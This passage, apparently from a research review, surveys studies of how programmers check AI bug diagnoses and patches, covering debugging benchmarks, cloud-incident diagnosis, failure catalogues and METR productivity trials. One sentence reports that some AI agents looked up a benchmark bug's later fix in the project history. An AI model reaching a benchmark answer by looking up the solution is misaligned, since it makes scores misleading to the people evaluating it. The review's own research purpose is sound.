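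Screen recordings help to explain this. Participants spent 21% of their time looking at the patches and most of the rest trying to understand the program. They spent only about 3% of their time on patches that made a drastic change, such as switching off a whole condition, although a patch of this kind was the right one for the PHP bug. When Cambronero and colleagues allowed 40 minutes per bug, half of the submissions were patches that participants had written themselves, compared with none when the limit was 20 to 25 minutes.

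The important difference is probably that Alaboudi and LaToza's participants could find out which answer was right. Each hypothesis came with a check that took a minute or two in a 40-line program, and if a fix was wrong, they would see immediately that the figure still didn't move. Cambronero and colleagues' participants had five patches that had all passed the only test available, so to choose among them they would have had to work out what the code was meant to do.

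Patches also leave less work than hypotheses, because a programmer can submit a patch as soon as they accept it. A programmer who accepts a hypothesis still has to write a fix, and may notice while writing it that the hypothesis makes no sense.

None of these experiments varied one such factor at a time, so this account remains a guess. The programs also differed greatly in size, and Cambronero and colleagues' participants saw four wrong answers for every right one, rather than an equal number. A better test would give some people only the wrong hypothesis, with instructions for testing it, and measure how quickly they abandoned it. Alaboudi and LaToza had no such group. Their result supports offering several testable causes when one of them is right, but an AI system can't guarantee that one will be.

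### The right component and the wrong cause

A diagnosis can also locate a fault correctly but get its cause wrong. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents DEFault++, a tool for finding faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. DEFault++ is a trained classifier that uses measurements taken while the network learns to detect a fault, then identify the affected component, and then the cause within that component. On 11 real faults, it identified the right component in eight cases, but in four of those eight the cause was wrong or missing.

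Jahan and colleagues then gave 21 people with experience of transformers four real debugging cases. Each person saw two cases with the tool's diagnosis and two without, and chose a repair for each. The diagnosis was entirely right in one case, but in the other three it named the right component and the wrong cause. For example, one network stores intermediate results for reuse. The tool correctly placed the fault in this store but attributed it to a failure to discard outdated entries, when the program had actually used the store before writing the newest entry.

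In the three cases where the diagnosis gave a wrong cause, participants chose the right repair 26 out of 33 times (79%) with the diagnosis and 16 out of 30 times (53%) without it. These nearly correct diagnoses helped, so the detour in the break-even formula would probably be negative here.

However, the task was easier than debugging. Participants selected a repair instead of writing one, so a correct component might have been enough to rule out most of the wrong options. With real code, someone who believed the stated cause could spend an hour rewriting how the program discards old entries. Jahan and colleagues also relied on participants' own time estimates, and each person saw only two cases in each condition, so they describe the difference without testing it for statistical significance.

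Average confidence also rose in all three cases, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on a five-point scale, even though the stated cause was wrong. In these cases, the extra confidence mostly accompanied better choices. But none of the diagnoses named the wrong component, the kind of error where extra confidence would be most likely to do damage.

### Wrong advice with a prover to catch it

If wrong patches do harm mainly because people accept them, a reliable automatic check should prevent most of the harm. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues came close to testing this in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), the only study discussed here whose participants used a language model. They asked 25 volunteers to repair nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write a precise specification next to the code. A tool called AutoProof then tries to prove mathematically that the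 code meets the specification. Participants could run AutoProof as often as they liked in the two hours they had, so they didn't have to rely on tests or their own judgment to know whether a fix worked.

Ten participants could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the other 15 had no AI. The group with AI solved fewer of the tasks and submitted more wrong solutions. Since they had the prover, participants who submitted wrong solutions probably knew these had failed but had run out of time or patience.

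Huang and colleagues watched about 50 hours of screen recordings to find out what had gone wrong. They describe a "hallucination loop" in which the model produces a wrong hypothesis about the bug, the programmer tries it, and the prover rejects it. The programmer then adjusts the code or asks again, and repeats the cycle several more times without getting closer to the cause. This typically happened on the two hardest tasks, for which the model couldn't produce a working fix. No one in the AI group solved the hardest task, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list.

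The model gave one participant a list of several supposed problems in that program. The list included the right fix along with irrelevant ones, and the model did not indicate which was most likely. The participant tried them one by one and gave up before reaching the right one. Other participants submitted small random variations of the model's code, hoping one would pass. Some started with their own wrong idea, such as that the specification was at fault, and phrased their questions in a way that led the model to the same idea.

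The prover could show these programmers that a fix had failed, but not whether the explanation behind it was wrong or just badly implemented. It kept them from accepting wrong fixes, but they still lost time and abandoned tasks while following wrong explanations. The break-even formula assumes that a programmer returns to unaided work after one wrong explanation. A programmer who asks the AI again instead gets another explanation from the same source, which may be just as wrong. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study needed 10.3 minutes to judge a wrong patch. At that rate, judging two in a row would take nearly as long as diagnosing and fixing the bug with only a list of suspicious lines, and judging three would take much longer.

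Participants sent an average of 2.8 prompts for each task they solved and 3.6 for each one they didn't. The difference by experience was much larger. Those with at least five years of programming experience sent 4.9 prompts on average (median 4), whereas the others sent 25 (median 23). The experienced group used the model's output 0.9 times on average, and the others used it ten times. Pasted code appeared in a final solution only once in the whole experiment.

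Programming novices solved more tasks with the model than without it, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Huang and colleagues still warn that novices are at particular risk from loops. The simplest explanation for the novices' better results is that many of their 25 prompts were useful. Bad advice also does little harm to a novice who would have failed anyway, but it takes up time in which an experienced programmer would probably have found a fix. Participants who knew Eiffel well also seemed to benefit from the model, perhaps because they could recognise bad suggestions quickly.

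The AI group had only ten people, so each of these comparisons rests on a handful of participants, and Huang and colleagues did no detailed statistical analysis for that reason. Fourteen people were supposed to be in the group, but four didn't turn up, and all the absences happened to be in that group. Participants also knew that the researchers could see their screens, so some may have wanted to show that they could manage without AI.

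The model is the larger problem. GPT-4o mini was a cheap model even in 2024, and its training data probably included little Eiffel, which is a rare language. Participants copied code and error messages into a chat window by hand, whereas a current coding agent could run the prover itself and discard failed fixes before anyone saw them. That would shorten many of these loops, or at least keep them from taking up the programmer's time. It would not help in the more common case where there is no formal specification to prove the code against.

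### Unfamiliar code, short tasks and missing costs

Almost none of the participants in these experiments already knew the code. Tao and colleagues excluded people who did, because their prior knowledge, rather than the patch, might have produced good results. A maintainer who has worked on a program for years would probably reject more wrong patches than a student new to it. The experiments may better represent someone reviewing an agent's pull request in an unfamiliar part of a large system.

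The tasks were also short. Alaboudi and LaToza allowed 37 minutes for each bug, and Zhang and colleagues allowed four hours for eight bugs. Real bugs can take days to fix, and nobody in these experiments measured how checking time grows with the length of the task, so the 10.3 minutes can't simply be scaled up to estimate the checking time for a real incident.

Participants had little reason to be careful, since a wrong fix had no consequences. At work, they might check more thoroughly to protect customers, or less thoroughly to meet other deadlines. They also had fewer resources than professionals usually have. Cambronero and colleagues allowed no additional debugging tools, Alaboudi and LaToza allowed no internet access, and nobody could ask the person who wrote a patch why it should work. A current AI system will answer that question, but the answer may also be wrong.

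The experiments provide usable figures for judging time and false acceptance in the cost model, but not for the detour. Measuring the detour requires many people who reject a wrong explanation and then continue debugging, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment produced only five such rejections. Jahan and colleagues' results suggest that the detour can save time overall when the explanation names the right component. The hallucination loops suggest that it can take up the rest of a session when each wrong explanation leads to another.

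## How often current AI diagnoses are wrong, and how they go wrong

The experiments with programmers show how people respond to wrong explanations. To measure how often AI systems give them, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of bugs or outages whose causes are already known. In tests from 2026, the best model for each task was right 99.9% of the time about single wrong lines in short programs, but only 29% of the time about slowdowns in a large cloud application. So p, the share of right explanations in the break-even formula, depends heavily on the kind of bug.

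### Seeded faults in short programs

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues tested AI models on easy bugs in October 2026. They took 144 solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a website for practising coding, and made 610 faulty copies with one wrong line each. The line might have a plus sign instead of a minus, or a number that was one too high. A typical program had about 13 lines. The models had probably seen many of these puzzles in training, so the researchers also rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways that left its behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs. This gave another 3,022 programs.

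Three models had to name the faulty line: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, which the researchers ran on their own server. The models received the puzzle's description and the code, but no tests. In the basic setting they couldn't run anything. In the other two they could run the program and step through it in a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its internal values. The researchers told the models to use these tools in one of those settings and let them decide in the other.

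| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A debugger still helps the weaker models a little. It removed about 60% of their remaining errors on the rewritten programs, but they processed 15 to 27 times as much text when using it. When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6% of runs and still got most of the benefit, mainly by running the program on a few inputs. Sol 6.1 had almost nothing to gain from the tools. Without them, each program took it about five seconds and cost about a third of a cent.

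With the cost model's example times, if 99.9% of answers are right and the checker misses 20% of errors, checking saves time overall only when an undetected error would waste more than about 150 hours.

In the few errors, the models often blamed code that looked odd but was harmless. Two of the rewriting methods wrapped conditions in double negatives, which don't change what the program does. These conditions made up less than 8% of the lines, yet Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 blamed one of them in about 70% of their new errors on those programs. The models were looking for one bug, and they picked the strangest-looking line. The missing lock in the duplicate-orders example is persuasive for much the same reason.

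Daxerer and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over directly to large projects. Programmers debugging real software rarely have an exact description of what the program should do, a guarantee that there is exactly one bug, and code that fits on one screen.

### Real bugs in distributed systems

Jiang and colleagues tested much harder cases in DistDebug-Bench, a set of 120 real bugs from 11 systems that run across many machines. The AI gets the original bug report, any attached logs, and the code from before the fix, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people marked the right blocks for each bug after studying the project's fix. The blocks had a median length of four lines.

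The main measure is coverage, the share of marked blocks that a diagnosis includes. Of 13 models, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 72.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.8% and GPT-5.5 at 70.0%, but these scores are too close to rank the three models. The oldest model, o4-mini, reached 42.1%. Coverage is not quite the same as p, and it probably makes the models look better than they are. GPT-6 Astra named 3.3 blocks per diagnosis on average, and fewer than half of those were right, so a reader would still have to work out which to believe.

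The content of the bug report mattered more than which of the leading models was used. On bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 94.8% if the report named a faulty function and 65.6% if it named none of the faulty code. Fifty of the 120 reports were of this second kind, where an engineer would most want help.

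One of the bugs was in ZooKeeper, a program that keeps several servers in agreement. After a restart, one server held a record that the others lacked. Much of the bug report was about how the servers elect a leader, so several AI runs searched the folder with the election code, found something plausible there and wrote a coherent but wrong explanation. The fault was in the server's shutdown function, which kept an old copy of the database in memory. In another ZooKeeper bug, the successful runs searched a log for the word "Exception", while the failed ones looked at particular line numbers or election entries and missed the decisive error.

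Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision. As evidence, they report that only 26 of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files that the AI had opened. But 71 of the 98 runs that stayed with those files succeeded (72%), compared with only nine of the 26 that ended elsewhere (35%). Staying was usually right, presumably because the first search had usually found the right place. When it hadn't, looking further seldom seems to have helped.

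A small pilot tested how a wrong diagnosis affects an AI that has to write the fix. Across six bugs, the repairing AI edited the marked code in 2 of 18 attempts without a diagnosis, 9 of 18 with a good one and none of 18 with a bad one. The difference between two and none could easily be due to chance. But attempts with a bad diagnosis cost about a quarter less than attempts with no diagnosis, much as the students in Zhang and colleagues' experiment finished sooner with wrong patches.

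Scores on public bugs can also be too high because the answers are public. In early runs, some AI agents found the later fix in the project's history. The bug report's hidden number appeared in 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts. Jiang and colleagues deleted the later history, then discarded and reran the affected attempts.

### Incidents in cloud services

Cloud applications often consist of dozens of small services that call one another, so a fault in one can appear as an error in another. To test whether AI can diagnose such faults, researchers usually inject them into demonstration applications. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 incidents of 57 types created this way in two applications, an online shop with 11 services and a ticket-booking system, TrainTicket, with 41. It includes the recorded output of standard diagnostic tools for each incident, so every model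 can investigate the same evidence. The model chooses what to look at, for up to 20 steps, and then names the faulty component and the type of fault.

On average, eleven models got both parts right in 59% of the shop incidents and 49% of the TrainTicket incidents. The best scores were 78% for GLM-5.1 on the shop and 68% for GPT-5 on TrainTicket. As with the distributed systems, accuracy varied widely. GLM-5.1 was right about 91% of the shop's easy faults, such as a service that fails to start and leaves an error message, but only 58% of its hard ones, which were performance problems and defects in the application's code. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults and none of the hard ones, in which a service became slow while every component looked healthy. The best model on those hard faults, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29%.

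*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 diagnostic runs on 500 TrainTicket incidents from another benchmark. It compared nine agent frameworks, the software that controls what data a model can see and how it may proceed. With the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, the frameworks identified the right service in 43% to 80% of incidents. The five designed specifically for diagnosing incidents did worst. The best ones let the model keep querying the data and change direction as it went. Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of these, ThinkDepth.ai, raised its accuracy from 79% to 90%.

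Most configurations did worse when the fault was further from the visible symptom. Claude Code running on Qwen3.5-Plus, for example, found 90% of faults two steps away but only 57% of those five steps away. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such decline.

Even when an AI named the right service, it often explained incompletely how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues compared each reported chain of services with a chain that people had checked by hand, and scored the links so that 1 means the AI reported every true link and no false ones. Among correct diagnoses, no configuration averaged more than 0.67. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy by 11 points but barely changed this score. A person checking the explanation link by link would therefore find gaps and errors even when the conclusion was right, which makes correct diagnoses slower to confirm and perhaps easier to reject by mistake.

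Riddell and colleagues reported far lower accuracies in January 2026. They tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 incidents in two applications. The models received a list of alerts and could look up how the services were connected. The best model's first answer correctly identified both the location and type of fault in 31% of cases on one application and 3.5% on the other. Random guessing would be correct in 2% and 0.1% of cases.

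### The reasoning failures behind wrong diagnoses

The more lasting part of Riddell and colleagues' study is its catalogue of 16 ways in which the models' reasoning went wrong.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Running the investigation | Keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts; treating an imagined tool result as real; speculating in circles; repeating steps without progress; miscalculating |
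| Understanding the system | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that shows the symptom; blaming one copy of a service when nothing singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming a causal link without support; relying on weak evidence; fixing on one hypothesis too early; drawing invalid inferences; contradicting itself |

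GPT-5 labelled about 3,000 runs with this catalogue and found around five kinds of failure in the average run. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its labellings and largely agreed with them. Four kinds of failure were most clearly associated with wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis, repeating steps, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after it had been contradicted. When one of these was present, the model was at least 45% less likely to be right. This doesn't prove that the failure caused the wrong answer, since a hard incident could produce both.

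More data sometimes made the reasoning worse. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts about calls between services, accuracy usually went up, by as much as seven points. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on them and gave less attention to rarer signals.

Lu and colleagues classified 154 wrong diagnoses by hand, all from ThinkDepth.ai, and later used the results to design DiagGuard, a tool that checks an agent's work. The AI held on to an early hypothesis despite conflicting evidence in 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures and 35% of Qwen3.5-Plus's. A more common error, found in more than half of each model's failures, was claiming that a fault had passed from one service to another without testing that link.

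Qwen3.5-Plus more often failed to collect evidence. In 52% of its failures, it never compared the incident with normal operation, so it could mistake a long-standing oddity for the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually had the evidence but misread it. In 86% of its failures, it misunderstood what a measurement meant, for instance by confusing the service that makes a call with the one that answers it. If this difference holds for other models, better AI could make errors harder to catch, because a reviewer can spot a missing check from a list of what the AI looked at but has to understand the data to notice a misreading.

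Wang and colleagues examined 100 runs, across three models, in which the agent reached the correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it. In 73 of them, the agent saw a revealing error message and stopped without tracing it to the setting or component that caused it. In another 22, the agent guessed among several causes that still fitted the evidence. The agent established the cause in only five runs, by a valid route that the benchmark's designers had overlooked.

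### What counts as a right diagnosis

Measured accuracy depends on what the benchmark grades. On the shop incidents in Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 named the right component in 86% of cases, both the right component and the right type of fault in 68%, and both with complete evidence in only 35%. A benchmark that graded location alone would count as correct the 18% of diagnoses that named the right component but gave the wrong type of fault or none. Such near misses make up more than half of GPT-5's errors on these incidents.

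Qwen3.5-Plus made the reverse error in about 15% of cases on TrainTicket, identifying the right type of fault but not the right component. For example, it might correctly identify a database failure but name the service that had logged the error as the faulty component. Lu and colleagues' 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a score for location alone, so it isn't comparable with the 68% for GPT-5 on the same application.

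Strict grading of locations has the opposite problem, in that it can fail a good diagnosis. In some of their rewritten programs, Daxerer and colleagues spread the faulty statement over several lines, and they accepted any of those lines as correct. Requiring the exact line with the error would have lowered Luna 6's score on the rewritten programs from 96.7% to 89.4%. That would have been unfair, because in a sample of 135 answers that named another line of the right statement, 133 described the actual fault.

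Unfair grading is harder to judge with large systems. Jiang and colleagues reread 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that had scored zero, without looking at the scores while judging them. Nine had the wrong hypothesis. Seven were incomplete because they lacked the decisive link or stayed superficial. The other four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different place where a programmer could reasonably have fixed it. The zero was therefore fair for 16 of the 20, at least if a diagnosis had to be a complete explanation.

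In a larger check, two AI reviewers judged 178 marked blocks that had been graded as missed. Both agreed that a diagnosis had in fact found the fault for only 4.5% of them, which would add about two points to the average coverage. GPT-6 Astra, one of the reviewers, accepted 16%, which would add seven points. Unfair grading therefore explains some of the errors on this benchmark, but probably not most of them.

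Cloud-OpsBench's stricter grade, which requires both the component and the type to be right, is the better estimate of p, because an engineer with the right component but the wrong mechanism still has to diagnose the bug. In the cost model's example, the break-even accuracy was 42% with perfect checking and 73% with careless checking. By that standard, GLM-5.1 would save time on easy shop faults, where it scored 91%, and Qwen3.5-Plus would lose time on hard TrainTicket faults, where it scored 29%, with either kind of checking. GPT-5 scored 68%, so whether it saves time depends on how well people check. This comparison is only a rough guide because the example's times come from small Java bugs.

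A team's own p may also differ from any benchmark average. If coding agents fix the easy bugs by themselves, most of the explanations that reach a person will be about hard bugs.

### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

Checking would take much less work if an AI's confidence showed which answers to doubt. That confidence would have to be calibrated, so that about 80% of diagnoses given with 80% confidence are right. None of these five studies compares stated confidence with correctness, so they leave open whether the savings Ahuja found with financial documents are possible for bugs, though they contain several indirect clues.

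Riddell and colleagues asked for three hypotheses in ranked order, which gives a crude measure of confidence. The ranking was less informative on the harder application, where the model was wrong more often. Without tools, Qwen 3 (32B), the most accurate model, included the complete right answer among its three hypotheses in 36% of cases on the easier application and ranked it first in 31%. On the harder application, it included the right answer in 7.4% of cases and ranked it first in 1.9%, or about a quarter of the cases where it included it. With tools, that share was 40%. A random order would put the right answer first in about a third of those cases.

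Asking the same question several times doesn't help much either. If someone could always pick the best of GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at each DistDebug-Bench bug, its coverage would rise only from 72.6% to 76.5%. Most of its errors recur, so three matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is right. Results varied more when Lu and colleagues ran the model Doubao five times on another set of incidents. A single run was right 43.5% of the time, and at least one of the five was right for 62% of incidents.

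The figures for Cloud-OpsBench imply that GPT-5 was right much more often when it had collected all the evidence needed to establish the cause. On the shop incidents, it was right 90% of the time with complete evidence and 54% of the time without it. On TrainTicket, the shares were 96% and 49%. Part of the gap may arise because some incidents are easier both to solve and to document. A reviewer also doesn't have the answer key that defines complete evidence. Still, asking an AI what it looked at to rule out the alternatives is probably more useful than asking how sure it is.

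A long investigation is another visible clue that a diagnosis may be wrong, even though it can look thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 38 rounds of queries when it was wrong and 31 when it was right. Failed runs were longer in every framework that investigates step by step.

### Which figures will date fastest

The accuracies Riddell and colleagues reported are already out of date. Their models were small or old by the standards of early 2026, and the best of them scored 3.5% on the same online shop application where GLM-5.1 later scored 78%, though with different faults and tools. The Cloud-OpsBench scores for GPT-5 and other models from 2025 will probably be out of date soon too. On DistDebug-Bench, with the test unchanged, coverage rose from 42% for o4-mini to 60% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 67% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for GPT-6 Astra.

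Differences in how well models diagnose different kinds of bugs are changing more slowly. On DistDebug-Bench bugs without a stack trace, GPT-5.2-Codex covered 38 percentage points less of the faulty code when the bug report named none of that code than when it named a faulty function. For GPT-6 Astra, the gap was still 29 points.

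## Productivity trials and studies of how programmers spend their time

Benchmarks can show how often an AI's diagnosis is right, but not how long people spend checking it. Researchers have studied this by comparing how long tasks take with and without AI, or by recording what programmers do from minute to minute. The comparisons mostly time whole tasks, so checking is only part of what they measure.

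### METR's trial in early 2025

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), used AI models that are now long out of date. The researchers ran it for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects (software whose code is public) for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug reports and feature requests. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

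Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. After a rejection, some tried a different prompt and others went back to their original code. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. One developer lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and solved the problem without AI.

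In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers who could use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. Reviewing and cleanup would account for about 11 of the 119 minutes and waiting for about five, which together are less than the 19 extra minutes. Developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so prompting, testing and idle time must account for the rest. The 9% probably understates checking, because running AI-written code to see whether it works looks like ordinary testing in a recording.

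Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The AI was unreliable, and it did worse in large, complex projects like these, which averaged over a million lines of code. The developers already knew their code so well that the AI could add little, and much of their knowledge was unwritten and so unavailable to the AI. For example, one developer knew that a certain line had to stay for the sake of older versions. The fifth reason was the developers' over-optimism about AI. Nobody had to use it, so developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped.

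This trial's results combine bug fixes with new features and do not separate the tasks in which the AI misdiagnosed a bug. There would also have been very few of these to analyse. If half of the 136 tasks with AI had been bug fixes, and the AI had misdiagnosed a fifth of those bugs, the estimate would be based on about 14 tasks. The 44% acceptance rate also cannot be used as p, the share of right explanations in the break-even formula, because accepted code was not necessarily right. More than half of the developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

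### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, the estimated change in task time was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero.

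METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks for which AI would have saved the most time. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

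Coding agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. In the first trial, developers lost the time they spent waiting for AI. A developer running several agents can use that time for other work, but still has to read what each agent produces. Checking could become a larger share of a developer's own work on a task even as the total amount of that work falls. METR's figures can't show whether this happened.

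### Why people feel faster than they are

Because trials have become so difficult, researchers increasingly rely on surveys. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable AI made their work, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected the estimate for speed to be higher than the one for value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

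Working three times as fast would cut task time by two thirds, far more than METR measured in either group of its second trial. The survey covered different people and somewhat later tools, but METR also gives reasons to doubt the answers. In the first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. METR found public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

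Wrong answers also seem to have very little effect on self-reported productivity. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of employees at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. In 91% of their evaluations of coding agents, technical staff said the agent had saved them time in the past week, with a median of ten hours. When asked what had cost them time, 49% of those who gave a substantive answer described wrong or low-quality output and 18% described checking. But people who mentioned bad output reported the same median saving as the others, nine hours, and rated their productivity almost as high (4.2 against 4.3 out of 5).

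One explanation is that the wrong answers took little time compared with what the agents saved, and another is that people estimate the saving from the tasks that went well and forget to subtract the time lost on the others. The survey can't distinguish between the two, and respondents reported only the time that their own tool had saved or lost them. When Agarwal and colleagues asked separately about coworkers' work, 55% of respondents said they had handled material that they suspected was AI-generated. This took an average of 1.6 hours a week, and team leads encountered it more often than others. A company that adds up its employees' reported savings without subtracting these hours will overestimate the total.

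JetBrains also recorded how much its engineers used the agents. In weeks when the agents processed twice as much text as usual for an engineer, that engineer made only about 10% more code changes. This doesn't refute the ten-hour figure, because engineers also used the agents for research, analysis and planning, which may not lead to code changes.

People may feel faster with AI because the work feels easier. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) had students in Italy and Denmark do two 20-minute programming tasks, one with an AI assistant and one without. They recorded brain activity and eye movements for 60 students. On the first task, students with AI scored lower on a brain-wave measure that tends to rise with mental effort. On the second, they blinked more, which can mean that people are concentrating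 less. These differences were small, as whether a student had AI explained 4% of the variation in the brain-wave measure and 7% in blinking.

The students also rated their workload in six ways, and the researchers scored their code. If AI distorts people's sense of how they are doing, the relationship between ratings and scores should change when they use it. It changed only for physical demand, probably the least important of the six for programming. Burelli and colleagues had planned to measure completion time but left it out of the analysis, so they did not test whether the students felt faster than they were. They cite a 2022 experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which an AI assistant did not improve speed or success, yet 79% of participants preferred to have it. Some developers in METR's first trial said that working with AI took less effort. People may sensibly choose a tool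 because it takes less effort, but they can't tell from that whether it saves time.

### How much of the time goes into checking

The most detailed breakdown of checking time comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2022), a study of an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as people typed. Twenty-one programmers at a large company each did a short coding task, then immediately watched a recording of their session and labelled each moment with one of 12 activities. They spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code, which came second. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%, and everything to do with Copilot, including writing prompts and waiting, took just over half.

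In a study by Mozannar and colleagues, Copilot made 1,024 suggestions, or about one every 15 seconds, and the programmers accepted a third of them. They sometimes accepted a suggestion before thinking about it, for example to see how Copilot would continue. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds on each of these suggestions before accepting it, but 15.2 seconds including the time they spent checking it afterwards. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Software that records only the time until someone clicks "accept" would miss most of this work. The same could easily happen with an explanation of a bug, which an engineer might accept in a minute and then spend the afternoon testing.

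Some of the checking in the 22.4% replaced time that the programmers would have spent writing code, so the figure is not a net loss. Mozannar and colleagues had no group without Copilot, so they couldn't calculate the difference. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with and without AI among 76 people, most of them from university courses. The people with AI concentrated more on creating code and on evaluating and verifying the results. But people who rarely or never used AI were put in the group without it, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

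In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 28 people, mostly students, as they repaired three small Java programs. The programs contained code from Copilot with 12 known bugs, such as one that gave a lion feathers. The researchers told half of the participants that an AI had written the code, and most of the others didn't realise it.

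Those who knew fixed 58% of the bugs, and those who didn't fixed 45%. The informed group also searched the code more and reported a higher workload. Everyone had 20 minutes per program, so the experiment measured how many bugs people fixed in that time, not how long a thorough check takes. Participants also knew that there were errors to find, whereas a programmer with a plausible explanation of a real bug doesn't know whether the explanation contains an error.

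Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study deleted the AI's code and wrote their own. One had spent a long time working out the details of the generated code for a fairly simple task, and said it might be better to start from scratch next time. In the cost model's terms, checking had taken longer than doing the work unaided, which the participant discovered only afterward.

A survey of developers at two points in time also suggests that AI saves less time on checking than on other work. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 69% of respondents believed they now spent less time overall on six development tasks. On average, respondents reported saving time on every task except reviewing. Among people who answered both times, there was a significant shift towards verification. These are self-reports too, so the direction of the changes is more credible than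 their size.

### Checking the work of coding agents

A coding agent may work for several minutes and then present changes to many files at once, so there is more to check and less reason to follow each step. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot as an agent to add features to an unfamiliar web application. They grouped the developers by how well their code worked and how well they could explain it. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. One developer couldn't explain how their code worked, even though it passed most of the tests. The study is too small to show that asking the agent for checks causes people to do fewer of their own.

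Vibe coding means building software almost entirely by describing what you want to an AI. In the sessions recorded for *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the AI was generating code for a quarter of the time, while people mostly watched. They spent the second half of a session mainly on inspection, usually switching between the chat and a preview of the result, but a typical look lasted only nine seconds. That is long enough to notice a misplaced button in the preview, but it would not reveal that a shop sometimes creates two orders when a reply arrives late.

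People who skip checking now may have to do it later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants built a website with a coding agent or mostly by themselves, then answered questions about the code and extended it. According to a summary in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the agents improved performance on the first task but reduced understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when participants extended the code without the agent. Burelli and colleagues describe a similar result by Sankaranarayanan (2026), in which 77% of people who had used AI freely failed at later maintenance without it, compared with 39% of people whose use of AI had been more structured. Both groups had been equally productive at first. Measuring only the first task would have missed these later problems in both studies.

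### Trials of bug fixing alone

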